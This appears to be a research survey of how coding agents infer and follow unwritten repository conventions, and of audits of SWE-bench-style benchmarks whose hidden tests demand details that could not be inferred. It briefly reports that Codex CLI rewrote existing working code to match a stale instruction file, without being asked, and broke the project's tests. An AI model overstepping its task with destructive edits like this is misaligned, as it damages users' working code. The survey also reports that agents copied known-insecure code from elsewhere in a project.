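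RepoNorm finds norms in two ways. In explicit extraction, a language model proposes norms from documents, configuration and automated workflows, and the system checks that each quotation occurs in the source. A separate model check then assesses whether the text supports the rule, the scope and the condition. In the pytest example, a norm that required developers to convert all the old tests would fail this check, because the sentence covers only new tests.

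Implicit inference looks for norms that nobody wrote down. It proceeds in steps, which He and colleagues illustrate with Jinja's filters:

1. A language model describes what small units of code do. It notices that the filters `first` and `random`, which pick an item from a sequence, both return Jinja's "undefined" value when the sequence is empty. This value stands for a missing result.
2. From these observations, a model proposes a general rule: every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value returns "undefined" for an empty one.
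3. RepoNorm defines the population of code that could confirm or contradict the rule, in this case all the functions in the file that contains the filters. It inspects all of them or a sample, and keeps a record of how many it didn't inspect.
4. It labels each inspected function as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support it. `sum` contradicts it by returning its starting value, normally zero, and `join` contradicts it by returning an empty string.
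5. RepoNorm may refine the rule once and check it again. It narrows the rule to filters that select one of the items they receive. `sum` and `join` combine items instead, so they no longer count against it.

Defining the population in advance matters because a model that looked only for supporting examples would have kept the broader rule. An engineer who followed that rule when adding a `product` filter, which multiplies numbers, would make it return "undefined" for an empty list. The closest precedent, `sum`, suggests returning the starting value instead.

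The narrower rule has five supporting examples, but `min` and `max` share a helper function, so RepoNorm doesn't treat those two as independent evidence. A new filter that picks the longest string clearly selects an item, so a hidden test that required "undefined" for an empty list would have good support in the repository. A `median` filter is less clear because it selects the middle item of an odd-length list but averages two items of an even-length one. The five examples don't settle which family it belongs to, so the same test would be much harder to defend.

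RepoNorm then runs a final verification on the candidates from both routes. It gathers the evidence for and against each one and may search the project's history to resolve a specific doubt. For Jinja, it can confirm from the history that the behaviour survived when developers moved the asynchronous version of `first` into the same file as the ordinary one. Verification can trigger one more round of refinement, after which RepoNorm accepts the norm, rejects it or leaves it for review. It labels accepted norms as required, recommended or observed. The rule on empty input is only observed, because Jinja's developers never wrote it down.

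### Two patches that passed their tests

To measure how well agents comply with such norms, He and colleagues adapted tasks from CooperBench, the benchmark that Du and colleagues audited, and checked compliance separately from functional tests. Two patches by agents working without RepoNorm show why the separate check was useful.

The first task was to add the `case_sensitive` option to Jinja's `groupby` filter. The agent wrote the feature, added tests in two files and updated the documentation inside the code, and its patch passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't add a changelog entry, which the prompt never mentioned. This requirement is easy to infer, because Jinja's contribution guide states it and the changelog has an "Unreleased" section for new entries. Contributors have to add an entry in that section, but they can decide how to word it.

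The other patch was for tiktoken, which splits text into the units that language models process. Python strings sometimes contain surrogates, which are halves of characters that UTF-16 encodes in two parts. Tiktoken's core encoder rejects them, so the existing method catches the error, repairs the text and tries again. The agent had to add an option for encoding text in chunks. It kept the repair on the ordinary path, as the prompt required, but its new chunking path called the core encoder directly, without the repair. The patch still passed all 18 functional checks.

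A comment beside the existing repair explains what the repair is for, and the explanation applies equally to any new path that calls the same encoder. This is stronger evidence of what the chunking path needs than the wording of the prompt, which requested the repair only on the ordinary path. Still, one could argue that the prompt misled the agent, since a reader who follows Grice might conclude from it that the chunking path didn't need the repair.

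### How often agents comply

The full benchmark, RepoNormBench, has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects and 160 reference norms, many of which apply to several tasks. He and colleagues tested three lightweight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with and without the norms RepoNorm had found. They calculated the share of applicable norms that each patch satisfied, leaving out undecided checks, and averaged it over the tasks. Each cell in the table gives the rate without RepoNorm, the rate with it, and the relative change.

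| Norms | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.6% → 72.6% (+10.8%) | 63.9% → 68.7% (+7.4%) | 57.6% → 63.4% (+10.0%) |
| Contribution (tests, documentation, changelog, style and similar) | 33.8% → 49.2% (+45.4%) | 32.2% → 43.4% (+34.9%) | 25.3% → 33.3% (+31.6%) |
| Behaviour (results, interfaces, compatibility and similar) | 96.5% → 96.0% (−0.4%) | 94.8% → 93.8% (−1.0%) | 87.6% → 90.3% (+3.1%) |
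| Not explicitly stated in the prompt | 52.1% → 61.3% (+17.7%) | 50.1% → 55.8% (+11.3%) | 43.4% → 49.7% (+14.6%) |

The gains are smaller in absolute terms. DeepSeek's 45% relative improvement on contribution norms raised the share it met from about a third to about half. Unaided, the models already met most behavioural norms, and the small changes there could be due to chance. Most of the norms they missed concerned the work that accompanies a change, such as writing the changelog entry.

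General documentation was less useful. He and colleagues also gave the agents a guide to each repository, generated by CodeWiki, that described how the code was organized and what it did. Overall compliance barely changed, with relative differences between −2.7% and +1.3%. They suggest that an agent given a description of the code still has to work out which facts impose requirements.

With RepoNorm, the share of tasks that passed every functional test was 9.1 percentage points higher for DeepSeek, 7.4 for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemini, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Few patches both passed every functional test and satisfied every applicable norm. With RepoNorm, DeepSeek's patches did both on ten of 121 tasks, Qwen's on six and Gemini's on two.

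The norms were mostly accurate but far from complete. In a sample of 300, GPT-6-Astra judged 86% correct in every detail. On a smaller set of entries where two human reviewers agreed, its judgments matched theirs about 90% of the time. But the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms, or 22%. Adding candidates that an automated reviewer approved raised full coverage to 52.5% and lowered precision to 75%.

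Anyone using such a tool to audit hidden tests would have to allow for both kinds of error. RepoNorm misses most of the reference norms, so a requirement it doesn't find may still be inferable. Roughly one norm in seven contains a mistake, so a match doesn't prove that the requirement was fair, and someone still has to check the evidence behind it.

### Decisions that never reached the files

Some of a project's decisions exist only in discussions between developers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, extracted design constraints from past code reviews and linked 1,787 of them to 495 issues in six projects. Fewer than half of the agents' patches that passed the tests also satisfied all the constraints linked to the issue, as judged by a language model.

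Yu and colleagues' main example is a Django issue about duplicate results from a database. Developers first fixed it with a call to `distinct()`, which removes duplicates, but later reverted the change because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. Reviewers of a new pull request compared `distinct()` with two alternatives, `dict.fromkeys()` and `Exists()`, and chose `Exists()`. When the researchers gave the issue to an agent, it used `distinct()` and passed every test.

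An engineer with access to the project's history could have found the reverted change and ruled out `distinct()`. The reviewers gave their reasons for preferring `Exists()` to `dict.fromkeys()` in the discussion of the final fix, which took place after the agent's snapshot was taken.

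## Which unstated conventions do coding agents follow?

The agents that He and colleagues tested often didn't act on the evidence in a repository. To find out what makes an agent follow existing code, Zhu and colleagues ran 5,625 trials in which two solutions worked equally well and only the surroundings favoured one of them.

### Six choices with no wrong answer

For most of the trials, Zhu and colleagues built a small Python web service that tracks tasks and projects. It has six endpoints, which are addresses where other programs send requests. Three create, update and list tasks, three do the same for projects, and each has its own file. The agent had to add a seventh endpoint that returns a single task.

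Each trial left one implementation choice open. The hidden tests accepted either option, and a separate program recorded which one the agent had used. There were six such choices:

| Choice | Agents' default | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Names of true-or-false fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Task ID | the number `1` | the string `"1"` |
| Shape of the response | a flat object | the same object wrapped in a `data` field |
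| Missing task | build the error response on the spot | raise an error that central code handles |
| Label for a priority level | look it up in a dictionary | a chain of `if` statements |

The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Zhu and colleagues ran each agent 15 times under each condition it faced, using a fresh copy of the repository for each run.

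Zhu and colleagues first removed all six endpoints to see what the agents did without examples. They then restored the endpoints and varied which option each file used. Finally, they made all the existing code use one option and asked for the other, either with a written rule or with a sample of code.

### Shared defaults

Without examples, the agents chose the option in the table's middle column in 359 of 360 runs. All four agents had the same default for every choice. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the feature in Python, while each alternative adds a conversion, a wrapper or some other step that the task doesn't require.

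Models from two companies agreed almost perfectly in a repository with no example to follow. If a hidden test had required the number `1`, every agent would have passed, and the requirement would have looked inferable under *TestJack*'s majority rule. But the agents' agreement mostly reflects a shared habit. The database stores task IDs as numbers, which hints at that format, but a developer could reasonably have returned strings.

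When all six existing endpoints used the option opposite to the agents' default, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. For example, they used a dictionary for the priority labels in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but in none of the 60 runs where every endpoint used a chain of `if` statements.

### Nearby examples and distant ones

Real repositories are rarely so consistent. In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues started with all six files using one option and switched some of them to the other. When they switched one of the three task files, the agents adopted the new option in 21% of runs. This rose to 49% with two task files and 96% with all three. Switching the three project files instead had almost no effect, and the agents adopted the new option in only 13 of 360 runs (4%).

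The agents hadn't simply overlooked the project files. The files appeared in Sonnet's context in all 45 runs where it had to choose an ID format and at least one project file used strings. Sonnet discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs and still followed the task files every time.

That is a sensible way to resolve a conflict when the new endpoint returns a task. But the task files were always present and used the other option, so the 4% figure applies only to project files that contradict closer code. It doesn't show what agents do when the project files are the only precedent, as they would be for the first endpoint that deals with tasks. The project files did have some influence when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet wrapped its response in a `data` field in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files did so, and in all 15 when the project files did too.

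Even among the task files, the location of an example could matter more than the number of examples. In one comparison, two of the three files returned IDs as strings. When these were the files for creating and updating tasks, GPT-6 Sol never returned a string in 15 runs. When Zhu and colleagues moved the example from the create file to the list file, GPT-6 Sol returned a string in all 15 runs. A single `projectId` in the list file led Sonnet to adopt that style in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in the other files had no effect. Placement had no clear effect on Opus's choice of ID format. The list endpoint may have more influence because, like the new endpoint, it reads tasks without changing them, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

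Agents also needed stronger evidence for some conventions than for others. When two of three examples followed a convention for naming true-or-false fields, each agent followed it at most once in 15 runs, but when all three did, every agent followed it every time.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison between nearby and distant code in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing code to use one option or the other and asked agents to add an endpoint. For error handling, all 945 working solutions that they could classify followed the nearest code. For the shape of the response, 355 of 417 (85%) followed it. In every exception, the agent returned a flat object although the nearest code used a wrapper.

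### An instruction to follow conventions

The main caveat is that the prompt told the agents throughout the second stage to follow the existing code's conventions, without saying what they were. Many projects give contributors the same advice, but issue reports usually don't. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary this instruction, so their results don't show how much of the agents' tendency to follow precedent came from it.

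Other evidence suggests that agents copy existing code without being told to, though less strongly. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed sections of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill the gaps. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Agents wrote secure code an average of 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. Telling agents to follow the existing style made them copy vulnerabilities more, while warning them about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

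Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain insecure choices, and the agents cited similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. When asked to review the same code for bugs, the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. An agent may therefore follow a precedent that it can recognize as a mistake. If most agents reproduce a behaviour from the repository, that is evidence that they noticed it, but it does not show that a hidden test should require it.

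Copying a pattern is also different from reusing existing code. In experiments with a series of changes to one repository, *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents systematically failed to reuse earlier code. Showing them the complete source of earlier implementations barely helped. So an agent might imitate how a project handles dates and still write a second date parser instead of using the existing one.

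### The same test in different repositories

Suppose the prompt asks only for an endpoint that returns a task, but a hidden test requires the ID to be the string `"1"`. Zhu and colleagues' tests accepted both ID formats, but their counts show how many runs would have passed this stricter test. The verdicts in the last column are based on the definitions of inferable and arbitrary used so far.

| Existing endpoints that return string IDs | Runs that returned a string | Requirement that the ID be `"1"` |
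|---|---|---|
| None, because there are no endpoints | 0 of 60 | Arbitrary |
| None of the six | 0 of 60 | Arbitrary, and contrary to precedent |
| All three project endpoints, no task endpoints | 0 of 60 | Arbitrary, and contrary to the closest precedent |
| One task endpoint | 13 of 59 | Arbitrary, since most precedents point the other way |
| Two task endpoints | 49 of 60 | Debatable |
| All three task endpoints | 60 of 60 | Inferable |
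| All six | 60 of 60 | Inferable |

Every row has the same requested feature and the same test, so an auditor who reads only those can't tell the fair cases from the unfair ones. Aggarwal and Hu's judges are in roughly this position. The auditor also needs to know what the existing endpoints return and which of them most resembles the new one.

The row with two task endpoints is the hardest to judge. GPT-6 Sol's runs could all pass or all fail depending on which two files contained the strings, so a convergence rule could give opposite verdicts on repositories with the same number of examples. An engineer might find the difference justified if the list endpoint is the closest match. But an engineer who counted files would reach the same answer in both cases, and one who noticed that the files were mixed might reasonably keep the number that the database already stores.

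Agents can also miss a convention that is clear from the repository. In the open-source Go service, Zhu and colleagues made all the existing endpoints for the resource in question wrap their responses in a `data` field. GPT-6 Sol used the wrapper in all 30 runs, but Sonnet never did, even in the 15 runs where the endpoints for a related resource used it too. Sonnet would have failed a hidden test for the wrapper every time, even though the repository gave strong evidence for that requirement.

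### Tests left by earlier changes

Agents can also find conventions in existing tests, and benchmarks differ in how many of these tests they leave visible. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) unintentionally measured the effect of this difference. Its benchmark gives an agent 20 successive changes from a project's history as a chain of requests. One experiment compared how well agents handled the next request when the earlier code came from the agent itself or from the project's developers.

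Cuadron and Gupta ran this experiment twice, first with the developers' tests for the completed requests in the repository and then without them. The tests for the next request were hidden both times. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 passed 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the earlier tests, regardless of who had written the earlier code. They also ran two other models, but technical differences between those runs make their scores hard to compare.

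Both models already passed between about 93% and 95% of requests without the earlier tests, so the gain of 4 to 5 points probably removed more than half of the remaining failures.

Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons for the gain. An agent that can run the earlier tests finds out when it has broken something. The earlier tests also contain names, function signatures and conventions that the next hidden tests rely on, which Cuadron and Gupta call "interface leakage". The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so the share of the gain that came from conventions is unknown.

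For an engineer on a real project, last month's tests are ordinary evidence of how the project names things, though it is natural for a benchmark designer to call this leakage. Removing those tests from a benchmark can turn an inferable convention into an arbitrary requirement, even if the prompt and grader stay the same.

### When a written rule contradicts the code

In the third stage of their experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the prompt could override a convention that all six existing endpoints followed. They used two of the six choices, the ID format and the response wrapper, and two of the agents, Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol. A run succeeded only if the patch passed the tests and used the requested option, which was the opposite of the existing convention.

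| Guidance in the prompt | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A sample of code that uses the option | 38 of 60 |
| A rule that names the option and gives it priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the sample every time, but Sonnet never did when the sample showed a string ID, as in `"id": str(task.id)`. This is surprising because in the second stage, one existing endpoint with string IDs was enough for Sonnet to use them in 10 of 15 runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a sample is one more precedent to weigh against those in the repository, whereas the rule specifies which to follow. A task author may therefore think a sample response in the prompt settles the format when an agent could still treat it as an illustration.

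The rule worked equally well when placed in the repository's instruction file for agents, which Claude Code and Codex CLI load automatically. All 60 runs in a separate set of trials followed it. In the four open-source services, adding a rule to that file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

Those rules included a statement that they took priority over the code. Agents can follow a rule over the code even without such a statement, and even when the rule is out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages in a project that had switched to a logging tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI followed the file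 in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file.

Codex CLI went further in 20 of its 80 runs and rewrote existing code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, 91.4% of choices followed the code and the rewriting stopped.

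A hidden test drawn from a project like this would probably check for the convention in the code, because that is the one the developers use. An agent that obeyed the file would fail such a test. It would be harsh to call the agent's choice unreasonable, since it was following a direct instruction. But the file contained no instruction to rewrite working modules, so a grader could fairly penalize Codex CLI for the damage it caused by doing so.

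### How reliably do agents follow written instructions?

Zhu and colleagues got near-perfect results from capable models following one simple rule about one endpoint. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, ran a harder test. They added a line to the end of real instruction files, telling agents to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function they added or changed. A run counted as compliant only if the agent marked all of those functions.

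Claude Opus 5 followed the rule in 78.0% of runs when it was written as a direct order, and in 64.2% when it began with "If you add or modify a Python function". Claude Sonnet 5's compliance fell from 71.6% with the direct order to 17.3% when the rule began with "Never". The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-Next complied in fewer than 1.5% of runs with every wording. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so the differences may be due to the particular sentences rather than the styles. But their results show that a written rule doesn't guarantee compliance, even when the software supplies it to the agent.

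Agents often miss rules that they have to look for. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether agents obey projects' policies on AI-written contributions. In its tests, four agents opened the relevant policy file unprompted in only 12 of 347 runs. The agent can still read such a file, so a grader may reasonably enforce the rules in it. The score would then partly measure whether the agent thinks to read the project's guidelines.

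Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied coding agents outside experiments. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits (recorded sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 public repositories. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files. Voria and colleagues kept the 6,552 that were explicit, called for a concrete action and left a trace in the changed files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

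Another model then wrote ten checking scripts for each instruction and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script only if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched another script's. This left 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real commit.

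On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits where it applied, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% of them never. The average was 63.6% for instructions about implementation details and 49.2% for those about testing. Copilot's average was 66.0%, Claude Code's 52.2% and Codex's 51.2%, although the three agents worked from different files in different projects.

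These figures are rough. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, which makes rates of 0% and 100% more likely, although the split remained when Voria and colleagues dropped the instructions with the least evidence. The scripts were also unreliable. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction said. The most common mistake was overspecification, in which a script treated an example in the instruction file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. Other scripts were too lenient and reported compliance when there was nothing to check.

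Voria and colleagues also did not compare these agents with agents that worked without the file, so some of the instructions that agents always followed may have matched what they would have done anyway. In Zhu and colleagues' first stage, for example, agents always returned task IDs as numbers by default. They would have followed a file's instruction to do so every time, but the instruction would not have changed their behavior.

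## How often do hidden tests demand details nobody could infer?

A missed convention counts against an agent only if the agent could have found it. Since 2024, auditors have been looking for requirements that agents could not have found, and their estimates range from 1 task in 500 to more than half of tasks. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted and which tasks they examined.

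### Screening the original SWE-bench

The first large audit produced SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, OpenAI had professional developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers independently judging each one. Their ratings included how clear the issue was and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. Shakhabov (2026) reports in *Autonomous Code Review* that the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. Of the about 540 that remained, 500 became the new benchmark.

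The 68.3% is too high as an estimate of arbitrary requirements, because it also includes tasks that failed for other reasons, such as a vague issue. Aggarwal and Hu later used the same reviews to identify tasks where all three developers thought the tests were likely to reject valid solutions, but found the issue clear and recorded no other major problem. They found 112, or 6.6% of the 1,699. This figure is probably too low, because it includes only unanimous verdicts and excludes every task that had both a vague issue and strict tests.

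### The hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised.

The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- 35.5% (49 tasks) had what OpenAI called narrow tests, which enforce details of one implementation. The test that imports `get_annotation` is OpenAI's example.
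- 18.8% (26 tasks) had wide tests, which check for functionality that the prompt doesn't mention. OpenAI's example is the sympy task whose prompt covers one of three issues. Its complaint about a missing solution of zero doesn't suggest that the function should also work for composite moduli.
- 5.1% (7 tasks) had other faults.

These percentages apply only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason models fail. The 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests make up 54% of the audited set but 15% of the whole benchmark. The 15% is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. A model may consistently solve a task with an overspecified test, either because most programmers would make the expected choice or because the model remembers the answer.

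### When a model already knows the answer

OpenAI found evidence of such memories when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has hidden tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`. OpenAI says the prompt doesn't explicitly require this parameter.

OpenAI published part of GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task. The reasoning mentions an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Because the repository was a development version of Django 4.1, the model inferred that the parameter might not exist yet and decided to add it. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model's knowledge of it came from the release notes.

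The prompt's wording may still have hinted at the name, since OpenAI says only that the requirement wasn't explicit. But the model's success doesn't show whether it did, because the model had another way to get the answer.

Even if several models supply the same unstated name, they may all have memorized the same patch. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one Django fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from an Astropy fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers changed by another Django fix.

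One way to test whether a model is recalling an answer or inferring it is to withhold the evidence. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) gave models only the issue text, without the repository's structure, and asked for the path of the faulty file. The best result was 76% accuracy. Some of these answers could be good guesses, since an issue may mention the module where an error occurred, so the paper describes memorization as only a partial explanation for high benchmark scores. The same check would work for conventions. If a model produces the required name without seeing the repository, its success isn't evidence that the name can be inferred from the repository.

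### Three counts of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter used the prompts, the tests and earlier attempts by models to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

One review used investigator agents that could read nearby code, run tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. Suppose a prompt requests a new setting but doesn't cover what happens when its value is empty. If all the neighbouring settings fall back to a default, the agent should conclude that the new one should too. If they behave inconsistently, the prompt has a real gap. The agents repeated each investigation several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five engineers examined each task.

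The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, which OpenAI reports as 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so OpenAI counted the other 445 as sound without checking them in detail. Among the reviewed tasks, the rates were 70% and 87%.

The engineers' count may be higher because they read less of the surrounding code. OpenAI says that they formed their first judgment from the prompt, the tests and the reference patch, and doesn't mention the rest of the repository. A reviewer who hasn't seen the neighbouring settings can mistake a convention for a gap. But the two reviews differed most over low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. These were the engineers' main complaint in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' in 4.1%. The shares of tasks with other main complaints were similar, at roughly 25% for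 the engineers and 23% for the agents.

The engineers and the agent review agreed less about the type of defect than about whether a task was broken. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments matched the agent review's defect categories in 74% of cases.

The remaining 23% to 25% includes misleading prompts, so it still isn't a count of arbitrary requirements alone. In one task, the prompt's examples of a formatted table of contents begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that follows the examples will fail, even though the prompt addressed the detail.

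OpenAI also changed a definition between its audits. In February, a test was "wide" if it checked functionality the prompt didn't specify. In July, OpenAI renamed this category "underspecified prompts" and limited it to requirements that are "not reasonably inferable". February's 18.8% may therefore include some conventions that an engineer could have found in the repository. The definition of overly strict tests still has no such limit and refers only to details the prompt doesn't specify. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't recount them under a single definition.

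Two other groups have revised SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, released in September 2026, started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. Aggarwal and Hu report that 75 of these revisions dealt with overly narrow tests, which required particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour. That is about 10% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and it is another minimum because the project started from problems that were already known.

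In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks. An unstated test requirement was the main defect in 141 of them (19%). They repaired 119 of these and discarded the other 22.

One of the repaired tasks concerns vuls, a security scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. Under the original prompt, the scanner should use the name of an application's folder when it can't read the application's name. Two of the agents did this and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test required `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. No agent had passed the original task, but all five passed after Dan and colleagues added the missing detail to the prompt.

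Some of the requirements in the 141 tasks were probably fair, because Dan and colleagues' engineers required the prompt to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, even if the repository already made it clear. Only 25 of the 119 repairs came from flags that the engineers had confirmed. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole benchmark. The 19% figure therefore seems to cover both inferable and arbitrary unstated requirements.

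### Exact strings in a training set

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, applied one taxonomy of defects to three datasets, which allows a more direct comparison. One of their categories, "Unspecified Literal", covers exact values that the tests demand and the issue never mentions. For their automated checker, they reduced it to three conditions:

1. The test requires a fixed value, such as a string, a number or an error message.
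2. The reference patch introduces that value as a constant.
3. The value doesn't appear word for word in the issue.

They found this defect in 1 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In that task, the user asked for an error message in Astropy, an astronomy library, that identifies the missing columns in a table. The test requires a full sentence that begins "TimeSeries object is invalid" and lists both the expected columns and the ones found. A message that named only the missing column would satisfy the user but fail the test.

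The defect was much more common in the other datasets. It affected 9 of 300 tasks (3.0%) in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python, and 387 of 2,438 (15.9%) in SWE-Gym, a collection of Python tasks for training agents. In roughly one in six SWE-Gym tasks, a model could fix the reported problem and still receive no reward because it didn't produce the value the tests required.

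Two people independently labelled all the SWE-Gym and Multilingual tasks, and a third resolved their disagreements. The labels are fairly consistent, but the definition of a defective task doesn't account for the repository's conventions. If every error message in a project followed the same template, an engineer might predict most of a new one, and the task would still count as defective.

The figure of 1 in 500 also looks too low. Django's "0-0-0" test, which is in SWE-bench Verified, seems to fit the definition as well. It requires an exact string that the issue never mentions, but Wang and colleagues counted only the Astropy task. (Aggarwal and Hu's model judges, using a broader definition, flagged 117 of the same 500 tasks.)

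Exact values were only one source of unstated requirements in SWE-Gym. In 17.6% of its tasks, the pull request did more than the issue asked. In 14.0%, someone added to or changed the issue's requirements in a later discussion that the agent doesn't see. A task can belong to several categories, so these shares can't be added together.

Wang and colleagues also found that mismatches of all types between issues and pull requests were concentrated in the tasks that agents failed. Of the 34 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) had some mismatch, compared with 5.7% of tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. This helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults in its 138 difficult tasks.

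### Does it depend on how the tasks were made?

The table below lists the main counts. They measure different things, so only the three rows for exact values are directly comparable.

| Tasks | How they were made | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, before screening | Issues and tests taken from GitHub | Clear issue, but all three reviewers thought the tests unfair | 112 of 1,699 (6.6%) |
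| SWE-Gym | Issues and tests taken from GitHub | Exact value missing from the issue | 387 of 2,438 (15.9%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Issues and tests taken from GitHub | Exact value missing from the issue | 9 of 300 (3.0%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from GitHub that passed human screening | Exact value missing from the issue | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, hardest tasks | The same, limited to tasks o3 often failed | Narrow or wide tests | 75 of 138 (54%) |
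| SWE-bench Pro | Tests from GitHub, with requirements added to the prompt | Unstated test requirement as the main defect | 141 of 731 (19%) |

Comparing SWE-Gym with SWE-bench Verified suggests that human screening removes many tests for exact strings, even if the true rate in SWE-bench Verified is several times higher than 1 in 500. But screening may not explain the whole difference, because the two datasets draw on different projects. SWE-bench Multilingual also has a much lower rate than SWE-Gym, although Wang and colleagues describe both as products of the same kind of automated pipeline.

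Problems also occur outside benchmarks built from pull requests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), 28 of its tasks, roughly a third, needed repairs, and in 57% of those, the instructions and the checks didn't match. One task, `query-optimize`, required the database file to remain identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. An engineer might reasonably assume that the data should stay the same, but adding an index, a standard way to speed up a database query, would change the file without changing the data.

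Screening specifically for this fault seems to work well. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a dataset of software bugs, required that any reasonable fix pass the hidden tests. A test could demand the exact wording of an error message only if that wording was part of "the repository's contract". This rule takes account of the repository, which Wang and colleagues' definition of an unspecified literal does not. Four people then reviewed 50 bugs from the finished dataset. All four accepted the tests for 47 bugs, and three of the four accepted the tests for the rest. Since a majority never objected in these 50 cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of majority objections is below about 6%.

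### The details that recur

Error messages are among the clearest cases, because many different sentences can follow a project's habits.

Names and paths are more varied. In a SWE-bench Pro task for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the hidden tests require the function `get_best_parsable_locale` in a new file, `lib/ansible/module_utils/common/locale.py`. An engineer who looked at similar helper functions might choose the right folder, and `locale.py` is a natural filename for code about language settings, but the function's full name is much harder to guess.

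Tests often depend on names that are new to the repository. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* used a rule to collect names shared by the reference patch and its tests, and found at least one in 66 of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks and 29 of 40 Java tasks from another benchmark. These figures don't measure how common the problem is across either benchmark, because the study had already selected tasks whose patches introduce suitable names. They also include names that an engineer could predict from existing code.

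The study also had a language model rate how easily an engineer could recover names, paths and signatures in 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks. A 0 meant that the issue stated the detail, a 1 that the answer was somewhere in the repository, a 2 that convention narrowed the choice, and a 3 that the reference patch's author had chosen freely. Paths averaged 1.19, names 1.88 and function signatures 2.45. A signature lists the arguments a function accepts, so a test can depend on their names and order even when an agent has chosen the right function name.

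Orderings often cause fewer failures because agents usually make the expected choice, as they did with the list without duplicates. They also made the expected choice for the shape of an array and the type of an internal collection, two other details that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged.

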